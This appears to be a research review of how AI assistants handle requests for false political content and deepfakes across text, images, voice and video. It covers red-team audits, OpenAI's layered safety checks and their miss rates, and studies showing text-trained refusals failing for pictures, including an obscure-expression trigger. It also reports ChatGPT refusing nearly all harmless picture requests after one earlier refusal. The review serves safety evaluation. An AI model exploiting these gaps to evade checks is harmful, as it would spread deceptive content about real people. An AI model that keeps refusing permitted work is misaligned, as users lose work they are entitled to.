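One model in ChatGPT allowed a request that another had refused. OpenAI has since fixed this, but the case shows why consistency is hard to test. Two people who ask ChatGPT for the same picture may get different decisions because one chose a faster setting, and a tester comparing text with images could mistake that difference for an effect of the medium.

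Finally, the researchers asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, and most answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves. Since 2 August 2026, a California law has required companies to put digital labels in AI-generated images, but Ahmed (2026) found in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots weren't checking for them. Norden described Gemini as an exception that read the labels and answered more cautiously. Someone who received the senator's fake photograph and asked another assistant about it might be told it was real.

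### Pictures of candidates

*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) repeated the tests on six image generators in October and found real improvement at only one company. That company appears to be OpenAI, because ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons instead of realistic scenes. Using cartoons is a sensible way to apply a rule against deception, since it keeps the subject and removes the realism. However, Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI made a fake executive order it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled.

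OpenAI's new image generator did much worse that month in a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and keeps a database of false claims. NewsGuard tested it on false claims about candidates in the midterms, and it produced images conveying the claims in 80% of cases, according to *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026).

Both findings could be right. A safeguard that detects a scene of ballot fraud may miss a false accusation against a candidate, and OpenAI's 2025 guidance allows pictures of public figures who haven't opted out. The testers may also have used different versions of the tool, or NewsGuard may have counted cartoons that the Brennan Center considered safe.

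Some tools had the opposite weakness two years earlier, in March 2024, when the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) tested ChatGPT Plus, Midjourney, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. All four did badly on prompts about voting, but only some did badly on prompts about candidates. The Center's *Fake Image Factories* gives an overall failure rate of 41% on 40 prompts. Midjourney failed in 65% of its runs, although its own guidelines banned images meant to influence an election.

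At that time OpenAI still tried to block every picture of a public figure. In the month before the 2024 election, it rejected over 250,000 requests to depict the candidates on the two main presidential tickets (Greene et al., 2025). That total doesn't include requests that succeeded, or separate fake scandals from harmless pictures, such as a candidate opening a library. OpenAI dropped the general ban in March 2025, which would help explain why its tools now seem weaker on candidates than on voting, though the tests used different prompts.

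Chatbots can also spread false claims about a candidate in text. On 20 October 2026, a fake video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The Brennan Center and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue had mostly tested themes that fact-checkers have been rebutting for years. A new accusation against one person may have no published rebuttal when users first ask about it, so the good results for text may not extend to the senator's invented bribe.

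### False news in a preset voice

NewsGuard tested spoken answers in February 2026. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, describe an audit of ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+. They chose 20 false claims, divided equally between health, American politics, global news and foreign disinformation, and put each one to every product in three ways:

- an innocent question about whether the claim was true
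- a leading question that assumed it was true
- a hostile request for a script presenting it as true

Each product therefore received 60 prompts. Gemini Live repeated the false claim in 14 cases, ChatGPT Voice in 13 and Alexa+ in none. Gemini and ChatGPT did much worse on the 20 hostile requests, where one failed 45% of the time and the other 50%. Blachez and colleagues give ChatGPT the 45% rate and Gemini the 50% rate in their introduction, but reverse them in a later paragraph. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the two rates differ by only one claim out of 20.

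The hostile requests account for most of the failures. If a product repeated nine or ten claims in response to them, it repeated only three to five in response to the other 40 prompts. The chatbots the Brennan Center tested also did well when users asked about a claim. Comparing text with audio would therefore be misleading if the text test used questions and the audio test used requests for a fake broadcast.

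Some of the claims involved real people. Gemini Live produced a podcast segment with a false claim about the past training of a named federal immigration agent who had shot a woman in Minneapolis. The agent is closer to the purchasing manager than to the senator, since he became known through a single event. The segment used one of Gemini's own voices, so it didn't copy his likeness, but it could still damage his reputation. None of the three products was asked to speak as the person the claim was about, so the audit has no equivalent of the senator's recorded confession.

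Alexa+ shows that a voice assistant can refuse all of these requests, often while explaining why the claim is false. An Amazon executive credited its safeguards and its partnerships with news organisations. But the audit made only 20 hostile requests, and a product that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of refusing them all. The audit also didn't include legitimate requests, such as clearly labelled satire, so Alexa+ may just refuse more requests of every kind.

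### NewsGuard's results across media

NewsGuard has run similar tests in all four media, so its work comes closest to a comparison between them. In August 2025 it tested ten text chatbots on ten false claims, using the same three kinds of prompt as in the audio audit. ChatGPT repeated false claims in 40% of its text answers, and its voice product did so in 22% six months later. Gemini's rate was slightly higher in voice, at 23% compared with 17% in text.

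The two products' results did not move in the same direction from text to voice, which is some evidence against speech being generally safer or riskier than text. But the text and voice tests used different claims, and both companies had time to update their models between tests. Each chatbot also answered only 30 prompts in the text test, so two more failures would have brought Gemini's text result level with its voice result.

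The picture and video tests used only requests for material supporting a false claim, so their results are comparable only with the audio audit's results for hostile requests. OpenAI's Sora 2 made videos for 16 of 20 false claims in October 2025, and Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro made pictures for all 30 claims that NewsGuard tried that December. Both rates are far above the 45% and 50% for spoken scripts. On the face of it, companies guard speech more closely than pictures and video.

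The figures support that conclusion less strongly than they appear to, partly because the audio and image tests were scored differently. An audio answer counted as a failure if it repeated the false claim authoritatively. In an earlier image test, NewsGuard used a looser standard and counted pictures that "could be used to advance or bolster false narratives". A tool could therefore fail the image test by producing a picture of the senator at a lectern, even if nothing in the picture stated the claim.

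The same earlier test is also evidence that the medium alone does not determine how often a tool makes misleading content. On 20 claims, Grok made misleading images for 16, Midjourney for nine and OpenAI's DALL·E for two. All three tools were making images, yet their rates ranged from 10% to 80%, a wider gap than the one between spoken scripts and Sora's videos. OpenAI's image tools went from 10% in that test to 80% in the one about midterm candidates, though the two tests used different claims. A company's policy at the time seems to affect the result at least as much as the medium does.

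NewsGuard could remove much of this uncertainty by testing the same claims in every medium and scoring them by the same rule. It already has the database and the prompt types. It would also have to request comparable outputs, such as a news report in text, audio and video, and mark which claims accuse an identifiable person.

### Copied voices

Assistants with preset voices don't clone real people's voices, but specialised products do, and other organisations have tested those products. In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested six voice-cloning tools on eight American and European politicians. It asked each tool for five false statements about elections in each politician's voice. In 193 of the 240 attempts, it judged the result convincing. TAG24's *AI tool creates deceptive Biden and Trump images* reports the group's conclusion that people could easily manipulate all six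 tools.

This is the closest test to the senator's recording, because each clip made a real politician appear to say invented words. The 80% failure rate was about twice what the same group had found for image tools two months earlier. The comparison is rough, because the image test covered different companies and included voting scenes as well as candidates. Still, the higher failure rate for voices contrasts with OpenAI's rules, which are stricter for copied voices than for pictures.

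In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, published a test of six voice-cloning products and their safeguards against copying a voice without consent. Its researchers could easily copy a voice from publicly available audio with the products from ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify. These four companies relied on customers to tick a box or make a similar promise that they had the right to use the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had taken more steps to prevent copying without consent.

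The Consumer Reports test matters more for the purchasing manager than the one on politicians, because blocklists of famous people don't cover him. ElevenLabs' 2025 result may be out of date, since the company's 2026 description of its live reading suggests that it now asks for more than a ticked box for at least some kinds of copy.

### Recognising a face

In tests of face recognition, the user uploads an image of a real person and the assistant answers in text. In a July 2025 trial, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba named Barack Obama from a photograph. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 named him only after a change in their instructions, so they had been able to recognise him earlier but had declined to name him.

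None of the six models could name a little-known man from his usual profile picture, which suggests that private people are protected more by the models' inability to recognize them than by policy. Mistral's model misidentified Priscilla Chan as another woman who had often been photographed with Mark Zuckerberg. An assistant willing to name people can therefore misidentify someone, which could be harmful if the photograph shows something embarrassing.

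These models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The results also can't show whether an assistant that declines to name Obama would refuse to draw him. GPT-4.1 would not identify Obama in the trial, but ChatGPT could at the time generate pictures of public figures from their names.

### The tests side by side

The table covers the tests of what products generate.

| Tester and date | Output media | What the tester asked for | Matched across media? | Real people |
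|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan Center, 2026, reported by Ahmed | Text, images, audio and video | Answers about false claims in text, fabricated evidence in the other media | No, because the tasks differed | Not the focus, but some tools added real officials |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Text | Answers to voting questions and leading questions | No, one medium | Not the focus |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, March 2024 | Images | Pictures supporting false claims about voting or candidates | No, one medium | Some prompts, about candidates |
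| Center for Countering Digital Hate, May 2024, reported by TAG24 | Audio | False statements in politicians' voices | No, one medium | All 240 attempts, using eight politicians |
| Consumer Reports, March 2025 | Audio | Copies of a real voice | No, one medium | All, because the test was about copying real voices |
| NewsGuard's chatbot test, August 2025 | Text | Answers and false reports on ten claims | No, though the audio audit used the same prompt types | Not the focus |
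| NewsGuard's test of Sora 2, October 2025 | Video | Videos supporting 20 false claims | No, one medium | Not the focus |
| NewsGuard's test of Nano Banana Pro, December 2025 | Images | Pictures supporting 30 false claims | No, one medium | Not the focus |
| Blachez and colleagues, February 2026 | Audio | Answers and false reports on 20 claims | No, one medium | Some, including a named federal agent |
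| NewsGuard, October 2026 | Images | Pictures supporting false claims about candidates | No, one medium | All, because every claim was about a candidate |

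## How differences arise inside the systems

If ChatGPT writes the senator's monologue but refuses the photograph, OpenAI may have a stricter rule for pictures, or different parts of the system may have handled the two requests. OpenAI describes some of these parts in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. Laboratory studies, mostly of smaller models, suggest why a model that refuses a request in one medium may comply in another.

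### The path of a picture request

Suppose the user asks ChatGPT for the photograph of the senator confessing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes what happens next:

1. A safety classifier, a model trained to recognise forbidden requests, reads the request. If it finds a violation, ChatGPT refuses and the image model never receives the request.
2. A separate "safety reasoning model" checks everything sent to the image tool, including any photograph the user uploaded.
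3. The image model generates the picture.
4. The safety reasoning model examines the finished picture and can block it before the user sees it.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI added a check that considers the uploaded photograph and the written request together. A portrait and an instruction that each look harmless can together produce a damaging picture of the purchasing manager.

The monologue request goes through fewer steps. A language model reads it and writes the answer, and whether the model declines depends largely on its training. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) separated refusals that a model wrote itself from blocks, in which the system returned an error or nothing. GPT-5 wrote most of its refusals itself when the answer was text, but every refusal was a system block when the answer was a picture. Gemini 2.5 relied mostly on system blocks even for text, so this contrast between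 text and pictures fits OpenAI better than Google.

Despite extra checks on pictures, both GPT-5 and Gemini produced harmful content more often in pictures than in text. GPT-5 produced it in 6.2% of text-to-text tests and 26.4% of text-to-picture tests. For Gemini, the rates were 36.4% and 44.0%. If the image model never refuses a request itself, it will make whatever the checks fail to stop.

Three AI models rated the answers, and their ratings of GPT-5's text differed. One rated 2.1% of the text harmful and another 12.3%, but both rated between 27% and 29% of the pictures harmful, so the gap between text and pictures appears with both judges. Some of the gap could come from the prompts, because the requests for the two media weren't matched. Lee and colleagues adapted each harmful scenario to several picture tasks or several text tasks, but they wrote separate scenarios for the two groups,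 and only the picture group had a category for misuse of a person's likeness.

Video needs further checks. OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card lists safety models that examined users' comments and written descriptions of the generated scenes, as well as the request, the frames and the transcript.

### What the checks caught

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote adversarial prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. It let the model generate the pictures, had an automated grader judge each one ten times, and worked out which of the forbidden pictures its checks would have caught. It tested both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about the request and can search the web before it draws.

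| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of those caught by the check on the request | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share caught by the check on the picture | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden pictures that both checks missed | 27 | 58 |
| Misses as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

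Both modes had almost the same share of misses, but for different reasons. The standard mode often drew what the prompt asked for and relied on the checks to catch it. OpenAI had trained the thinking mode to turn a harmful request into a safe one, so it made far fewer forbidden pictures. The checks caught a smaller share of these, probably because they were harder to recognise.

The system could therefore handle the senator's photograph differently depending on the mode, even under the same policy and in the same medium. In standard mode it might refuse, while in thinking mode it might produce a picture of her at a lectern without the confession the user asked for. Training of this kind may also explain some of the pictures in the Brennan Center's tests that left out the incriminating detail without explanation, though other companies' tools did this too and may work differently.

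The thinking mode also makes the handling of pictures a little more like that of text, since it depends more on the model's own training. Lee and colleagues found that every picture refusal came from outside the model, but they tested an older system, so this may no longer be true of ChatGPT.

OpenAI reported results differently for Images 2.5, which comes in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. For Sunburst, 77.0% of adversarial prompts led to a safe picture, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a harmful picture that the user would have seen. For Flare, 1.41% led to such a harmful picture. OpenAI also ran Images 2.0 on the new test, where its failure rate was almost double the rate in the Images 2.0 system card, so the figures in the two models' cards are not comparable. None of the differences between Images 2.0 and 2.5 in how often users would have seen a harmful picture was statistically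 significant.

Neither card gives a rate for real people. The newer one puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a category called "other", along with religious figures, religious satire and attempts to trick the model. Sunburst showed a harmful picture for 1.64% of the prompts in that category. The rate for real people alone could be well above or below that, because the prompts about religion could have raised or lowered the average. A fake confession by a senator might also belong in the political category, where the rate was 0.35%.

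The same set of checks can treat sexual and political prompts very differently. It blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts but only 9.2% of the political ones. Safe pictures resulted from 10.4% of the sexual prompts and 90.4% of the political ones. Someone's impression of how often ChatGPT refuses will therefore depend on whether they test it with fake celebrity nudes or election scenes.

All of these prompts were meant to cause trouble, so the figures don't measure how often the checks stop a harmless picture, such as one of the senator opening a library. Such mistakes become more common as a company adds checks. If picture requests went through three checks, and each wrongly stopped 2% of harmless requests independently of the others, together they would stop almost 6%. Requests for a monologue that went through only one such check would be wrongly stopped about a third as often, even if nobody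 had decided to be stricter about pictures. These rates are invented, and OpenAI would have to publish the real ones before anyone could say how large the effect is.

### When a refusal learned in words does not reach pictures

Some newer models handle words and pictures together instead of passing the request to a separate image model. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) found that training such a model to refuse in words may not carry over to the pictures it makes. The study concerns output, comparing what a model can draw with what it can write.

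The researchers first tested ChatGPT, running GPT-5, on nine famous film posters. It got about 6% of the details they checked wrong when it reproduced the posters, and 45% wrong when it described them in words from memory. The descriptions sometimes included characters who weren't in the posters.

In a second experiment, the researchers made portraits of 600 invented people, gave each one a name, and trained two small open models to draw the right face from the name. Both models learned to draw the correct eyes, hair and accessories, but they did little better than guessing when asked to describe the same people in words. A model can therefore reproduce a person's likeness without being able to describe it, so a safeguard that relies on the model's written knowledge of a face could miss what the model is about to draw.

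The third experiment tested refusal directly, with pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. The researchers first taught one of the small models, Janus-Pro, to draw feet in response to an obscure expression. They then trained it, using only text, to refuse requests for pictures of feet. Afterward, it could still draw feet as well as before. It refused 89% of the requests that used ordinary words but only 24% of those that used the obscure expression, because the refusal had become attached to certain words rather than to what the picture would show.

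The researchers introduced the weakness deliberately, and refusal rates varied a lot between their three training runs, so the experiment can't show how common such gaps are in commercial products. A text-only model might also fail to recognise an expression it had rarely seen. A check on the finished picture, like the one in ChatGPT, doesn't depend on what the user called the subject. The experiment is better evidence for including such a check than for any particular failure rate.

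Extending a model to handle pictures may also weaken its refusals in text. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) compares the text model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Bagel and Tar, two models built from it that also handle pictures. On malicious requests for text, the original got a safety score of 0.981, while Bagel got 0.514 and Tar got 0.660. Of the seven tasks in the study, editing an existing picture had the weakest safety results. That task matters most to the purchasing manager, because a model can depict the manager only from an uploaded photograph.

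Safety training in text can help with pictures if developers deliberately carry it across. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) describes a way to steer separate image generators with the internal pattern that distinguishes safe from unsafe requests in a text model. The generators then made fewer unsafe pictures. Stronger steering quickly made one generator's pictures match the request less well, but it had little effect on how well others matched.

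### Pictures that users send

More of the research on transfer concerns input than output. In these studies, the user sends a picture and the model answers in text. They show how unevenly a model can apply its refusal training when only the form of the request changes. Because the output is always text, they can't explain why an assistant writes about the senator but won't draw her.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten open models that accept both words and pictures for "safety neurons", individual units whose activity makes a model refuse. They replaced each candidate's activity with its average level during harmless requests and measured whether the model became less likely to refuse. They repeated the search twice after switching off the units they had already found, because other units can take over.

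Researchers found an average of 88 safety neurons per model for harmful text, less than 0.01% of the total, and between zero and nine for harmful pictures. Switching off the text neurons cut refusals of openly harmful written requests by an average of 43 percentage points, while switching off the visual ones changed them by about one point.

The models' behaviour fits this pattern. They had mostly learned to refuse harmful text, and images had much less effect on whether they refused. Most models refused a harmful written request about as often whether the accompanying picture was harmful, harmless or blank. When only the picture was harmful, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time.

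Li and colleagues say the response to harmful pictures seems to be spread over many units rather than absent. They examined only the language part of each model, and more than four-fifths of the harmful pictures they used to find the neurons came from a single collection. In some models, switching off the text neurons mainly removed the usual wording of a refusal, while much of the decision to refuse remained.

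D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, reached a more hopeful result with a different method. They recorded a model's internal activity while it handled written requests, averaged it separately for requests the model refused and requests it accepted, and subtracted one average from the other:

*refusal direction = average activity when refusing − average activity when accepting*

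The result is a direction in the model's internal space. Shifting the model's activity further along this direction makes a refusal more likely. The researchers obtained the direction from text alone and then applied it to pictures. In most parts of the models they tested, this increased refusals of unsafe pictures more than refusals of safe ones.

Steering also caused many mistakes. At one layer of Google's Gemma 3, it made the model refuse 96.4% of safe pictures, because all pictures, including harmless ones, moved the model's activity towards refusal. D'Incà and colleagues corrected for this by measuring the activity that plain, randomly coloured images produced and subtracting it. The corrected method raised refusals by 59.4 percentage points on a test of harmful requests involving video, without any training on unsafe pictures or videos.

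The two studies are compatible, and two models appear in both. The ability to refuse seems to be mainly in the part of the model that learned from text. A harmful picture often fails to activate it, but researchers can strengthen the connection. The 96.4% figure describes a model under artificial steering, so it isn't evidence that ordinary assistants reject harmless pictures at a similar rate. It does show that a safeguard designed for text can respond to the presence of a picture instead of to harm.

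Reminding a model to be safe may not close the gap between how it handles text and images. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tests written safety guidance on three models, using 100 harmful instructions given either as text or inside an image. With the guidance, one model complied with none of the text versions but about half of the image versions. The other two models had smaller gaps of 14 and 19 percentage points.

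### Refusals that carry over to later requests

An assistant's answer can also depend on what happened earlier in the conversation. *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) tested this by hand in ChatGPT's web interface on 14 November 2025, when it ran GPT-5.1. DeVilling began 30 conversations by uploading a watermarked property photograph and asking ChatGPT to remove the text. After it refused, he asked for a clean recreation of the room, which it also refused. He then asked for four unrelated pictures: a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup on a table.

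ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 harmless requests, including the coffee cup every time. In ten conversations that began without the photograph, it made all 40 pictures requested. Each conversation ended with a request for a short computer program, and ChatGPT always wrote it. Starting a new conversation helped, but waiting didn't, at least within the roughly ten minutes tested.

DeVilling suggests two explanations. ChatGPT may have marked the conversation as risky and blocked all further pictures, or the image checks may have covered the whole conversation and wrongly treated the coffee cup as part of the earlier request. The four pictures that got through fit the second explanation slightly better, since a lasting mark should have blocked them too. In 13 conversations, ChatGPT's replies attributed the block to the earlier requests, but this is weak evidence because a language model may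 not have access to the reasons for a separate filter's decision.

The comparison is flawed because the ten successful conversations contained no upload. The photograph alone might have caused the later refusals, even without an earlier refusal. A third group, with an uploaded photograph and a permitted edit, would have settled this. The computer program was also an easy test for text, since it had nothing to do with pictures or copyright. One person ran the whole study on one product, which OpenAI has since updated, so the problem may be gone.

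None of the requests involved a real person, but the same thing could easily happen with the senator. If a user asked ChatGPT for the photograph of her confession and it refused, it might then also refuse to make a picture of her opening a library, while still agreeing to write the scene. This would look like a ban on pictures of politicians, but ChatGPT might make the library picture in a new conversation.

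### Rules and side effects

A difference between media can therefore have at least four causes: the company's rules, the checks it installs, the mistakes those checks make, and the gaps that training leaves. The company chooses the first two but may not have chosen the others. OpenAI's argument that video is more realistic than a still picture could justify a stricter rule for video, but not refusing a request for a coffee cup.

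The causes can also combine. In Bryan Cranston's case, Sora had a deliberate rule, but its checks failed to enforce it.

| Cause | Possible effect on the senator requests | What the company could change |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate rule | ChatGPT writes a labelled satire of her, but a video tool refuses to film it | The rule itself |
| Separate checks | A filter wrongly stops a picture of her opening a library, or misses a fake confession that the language model would have declined to write | The checks, after measuring both kinds of mistake in each medium |
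| Training that does not transfer | The model declines to write the false confession but draws it | The training, by including refusals of pictures, with a check on the finished picture as a backstop |
| Session state | After one refused picture, ChatGPT refuses harmless pictures of her but still writes about her | How much of the earlier conversation the checks take into account |

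## Experiments on how people respond to each medium

Companies that restrict pictures, voices and video more than text usually assume that these media deceive, persuade or hurt people more. These are separate effects. A voter might wrongly believe that a senator took a bribe and still vote for her, and a fake nude can do harm without deceiving anyone. Researchers have studied all three effects, but only some of their experiments tested the same content in more than one medium, and most of those predate today's AI generators.

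### Believing a clip and agreeing with it

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) is one of the largest comparisons of video with text. Its two experiments involved 7,609 Americans and 72 genuine clips, mostly political advertisements and the rest popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. For each message, each participant randomly received the video, a detailed transcript or nothing. Those who watched or read the message rated how sure they were that the event it presented had happened, for example that Senator Bernie Sanders had said public college should be free. Everyone also rated how far they agreed with the message.

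Compared with the transcript, video raised belief that the event had happened by 0.26 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.28 in the other. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. If the answers followed a bell curve, a gap of this size would put the average viewer above about 60% of the readers. Video raised agreement less than belief, by 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations over the transcript. The transcripts had moved agreement by only 0.07 and 0.14 compared with seeing nothing, so video roughly doubled a small effect.

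These results suggest that a convincing video of the senator would make more people think she had confessed, and that belief is most of the harm a fake confession does. The small effect on agreement matters more for a fake in which she argues for a policy.

Because the clips were real, they had none of the glitches that reveal a fake, so the experiments may be a fair guide to how people would respond to a flawless fake. However, viewers in 2021 had less reason to doubt a video than viewers do now. The experiments also made people pay attention to whatever they were given. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that video may attract more attention than text on social media, which would increase its effect. They also note that a well-written article may persuade better than a transcript.

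### The same falsehood in several media

In autumn 2020, Barari, Lucas and Munger showed 5,724 Americans a news feed in the style of Facebook for *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. They tested an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run for president that year. Different groups saw the scandal as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or a skit by an impersonator. Other groups saw an ordinary attack advertisement or no fake.

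The video and the text each deceived 42% of their audiences, and the audio deceived 44%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video lowered opinions of Warren slightly more than the audio and text did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The sample was probably large enough to reveal a substantial advantage for video. If the six groups were about equal in size, each had about 950 people, enough to detect a gap of six or seven percentage points fairly reliably. The advantage Wittenberg and colleagues found for real video would be about ten points in this experiment.

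The results may differ because flaws in the 2020 deepfake cancelled out the advantage of video. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, suggest that some participants may have noticed distortions or signs of satire, or known how easy it is to manipulate video. If flaws were the reason, the result may not hold for deepfakes from current generators.

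Other experiments on fakes have had conflicting results. Ching, Twomey and colleagues searched for research published up to April 2024 for *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (2025) and found 22 relevant papers, of which only six compared deepfakes with text or with text and photographs. In two of the six, Michael Hameleers and others presented false political statements both as text and as deepfakes of a politician, and people did not find the deepfakes more credible. Two papers by other teams found that deepfakes were more credible and more vivid than text. The remaining two found that deepfakes were no better than text at creating false memories.

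One of the memory studies, *Face/Off*, told people about nonexistent remakes of popular films. Its discussion describes an older experiment in which researchers tried to make adults remember a childhood balloon ride that had never happened. A misleading text worked on 80% of them and a doctored photograph on 50%, possibly because readers had to imagine the scene. A written story about the senator could therefore leave a stronger false memory than a picture. None of the 22 papers that Ching and colleagues reviewed followed people over a longer period, so they can't show which medium has the longer-lasting effect.

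There is less evidence on still pictures. Ching and colleagues cite an experiment in which a doctored photograph with text was more credible than the text alone. Because the photograph accompanied text, as it would in a captioned picture of the senator, the result supports caution about illustrated falsehoods more than about pictures on their own.

Video may also be harder to deny. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, report that politicians can gain support by falsely claiming that a real scandal is fake, but that this worked less well against video than against written reports. The senator might have the same difficulty truthfully denying a fake video, although these studies tested false denials.

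### Persuasion by chatbots

Some of the largest recent effects on opinion come from text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults either discussed a political issue with a language model or read a single persuasive message. With GPT-4o, the conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message, and with GPT-4.5 it was 52% more persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

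*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues and prepared in advance, moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers limited a model to messages of human length and speed in a later experiment, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

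The models' advantage therefore seems to come from how much information they can supply. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, so spoken replies might lose some of this advantage, but the experiments did not test them.

Chatbots can also affect behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on actions such as signing petitions.

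But most of these participants had agreed to a conversation in which the model tried to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these users' attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much.

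The secret campaign failed partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, 40% of the group never saw the chatbot mention it.

These experiments are good evidence that text is not a weak medium, but they do not show that it is stronger than video. The gap of 0.36 is between a persuasive conversation and an unrelated one, whereas Wittenberg and colleagues compared the same words in two forms. The experiments also concerned arguments about policy, and the chatbots, unlike Meta's celebrity characters, did not pose as real people. How much a conversation with a fake senator would add to a written confession is still unknown.

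### Telling real speeches from fake ones

Groh and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,215 people to test how well participants could tell real speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden from fabricated ones. They presented the same speeches in different forms. The fabricated speeches used an actor's voice in one experiment and a synthetic voice trained on the president's own in another.

| Form of the speech | Correct answers, fakes with an actor's voice | Correct answers, fakes with a synthetic voice |
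|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

Guessing would give about 50%. People were worst at judging transcripts and best at judging video, the medium that companies tend to restrict most. The columns also differ in other ways, since only the participants in the actor experiment knew that half the speeches were fake and learned the right answer after each one. But in a third experiment that compared the voices directly, synthetic voices also made fake videos harder to spot. Participants identified 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a synthetic one.

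People notice much less when nobody asks them to look for fakes. In the last experiment, Groh and colleagues asked 200 people only what came to mind. The participants expressed suspicion about 32% of the fake videos with sound, 13% of the fake audio recordings and 7% of the fake transcripts. They also expressed suspicion about 5% of the genuine transcripts, so they could hardly tell fake transcripts from genuine ones.

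These results do not necessarily mean that fake text is more dangerous. A transcript offers few clues about whether it is genuine, and someone who can't tell may give it little weight. Seeing and hearing a speaker makes people more confident that a real speech is genuine and gives them more chances to notice a fake. As generators improve, fakes should become harder to notice, but the extra confidence may remain. Fake video could then deceive people more than fake text, even though it did not in 2020. Testing this prediction would require comparing text with current video.

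The fakes that Groh and colleagues used were made by altering footage of a person speaking to the camera. Newer systems can generate the entire scene. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used 21 clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, paired with human-made videos on the same topics. People who overestimated their ability to tell the two kinds apart were more inclined to share the videos. The clips were about health, the environment and entertainment, and the study compared videos only with other videos, so it cannot show whether a fake of a senator would fool more people in video than in text.

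The content of a fake also affects whether people spot it. In a second task in the Warren study, only 21% of participants spotted a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about tax, while 89% spotted one of Trump announcing his resignation. This suggests that a fake bribery confession is likely to arouse more suspicion than a fake speech at a library.

Political loyalty also affects whether people believe a video, even a genuine one. Half of the Republicans in that task believed a real recording of Barack Obama hinting at a deal with Russia's president, compared with 20% of the Democrats. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in 106 popular comments on a fake recording of the Sudanese general al-Burhan. Many commenters distrusted the post, mainly because it conflicted with their politics, not because they detected an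 artificial voice.

### Recognising a copied voice

Listeners have become less reliable at spotting synthetic speech, although the studies used different voices and tasks. In *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 people identified 73% of the fakes. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used ElevenLabs to copy the voices of 220 people. Listeners identified the copies as artificial about 61% of the time and mistook real voices for artificial ones about a third of the time.

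People did worse at recognizing AI in more recent experiments. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people judged 16 excerpts in the style of scam calls and did worse on average than random guessing would have. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses but did not help them tell artificial voices from real ones.

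A voice can sound human without sounding like a particular person, so researchers test the two separately. Barrington and colleagues also played listeners a copy of a speaker's voice and a real recording of the same speaker. Listeners thought both were the same person about 80% of the time.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) found a lower rate in a test with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners matched a copy to its real speaker in 59% of judgments, just ten points below the 69% for two genuine recordings of the same speaker made on different occasions. They wrongly matched two different speakers in 26% of judgments.

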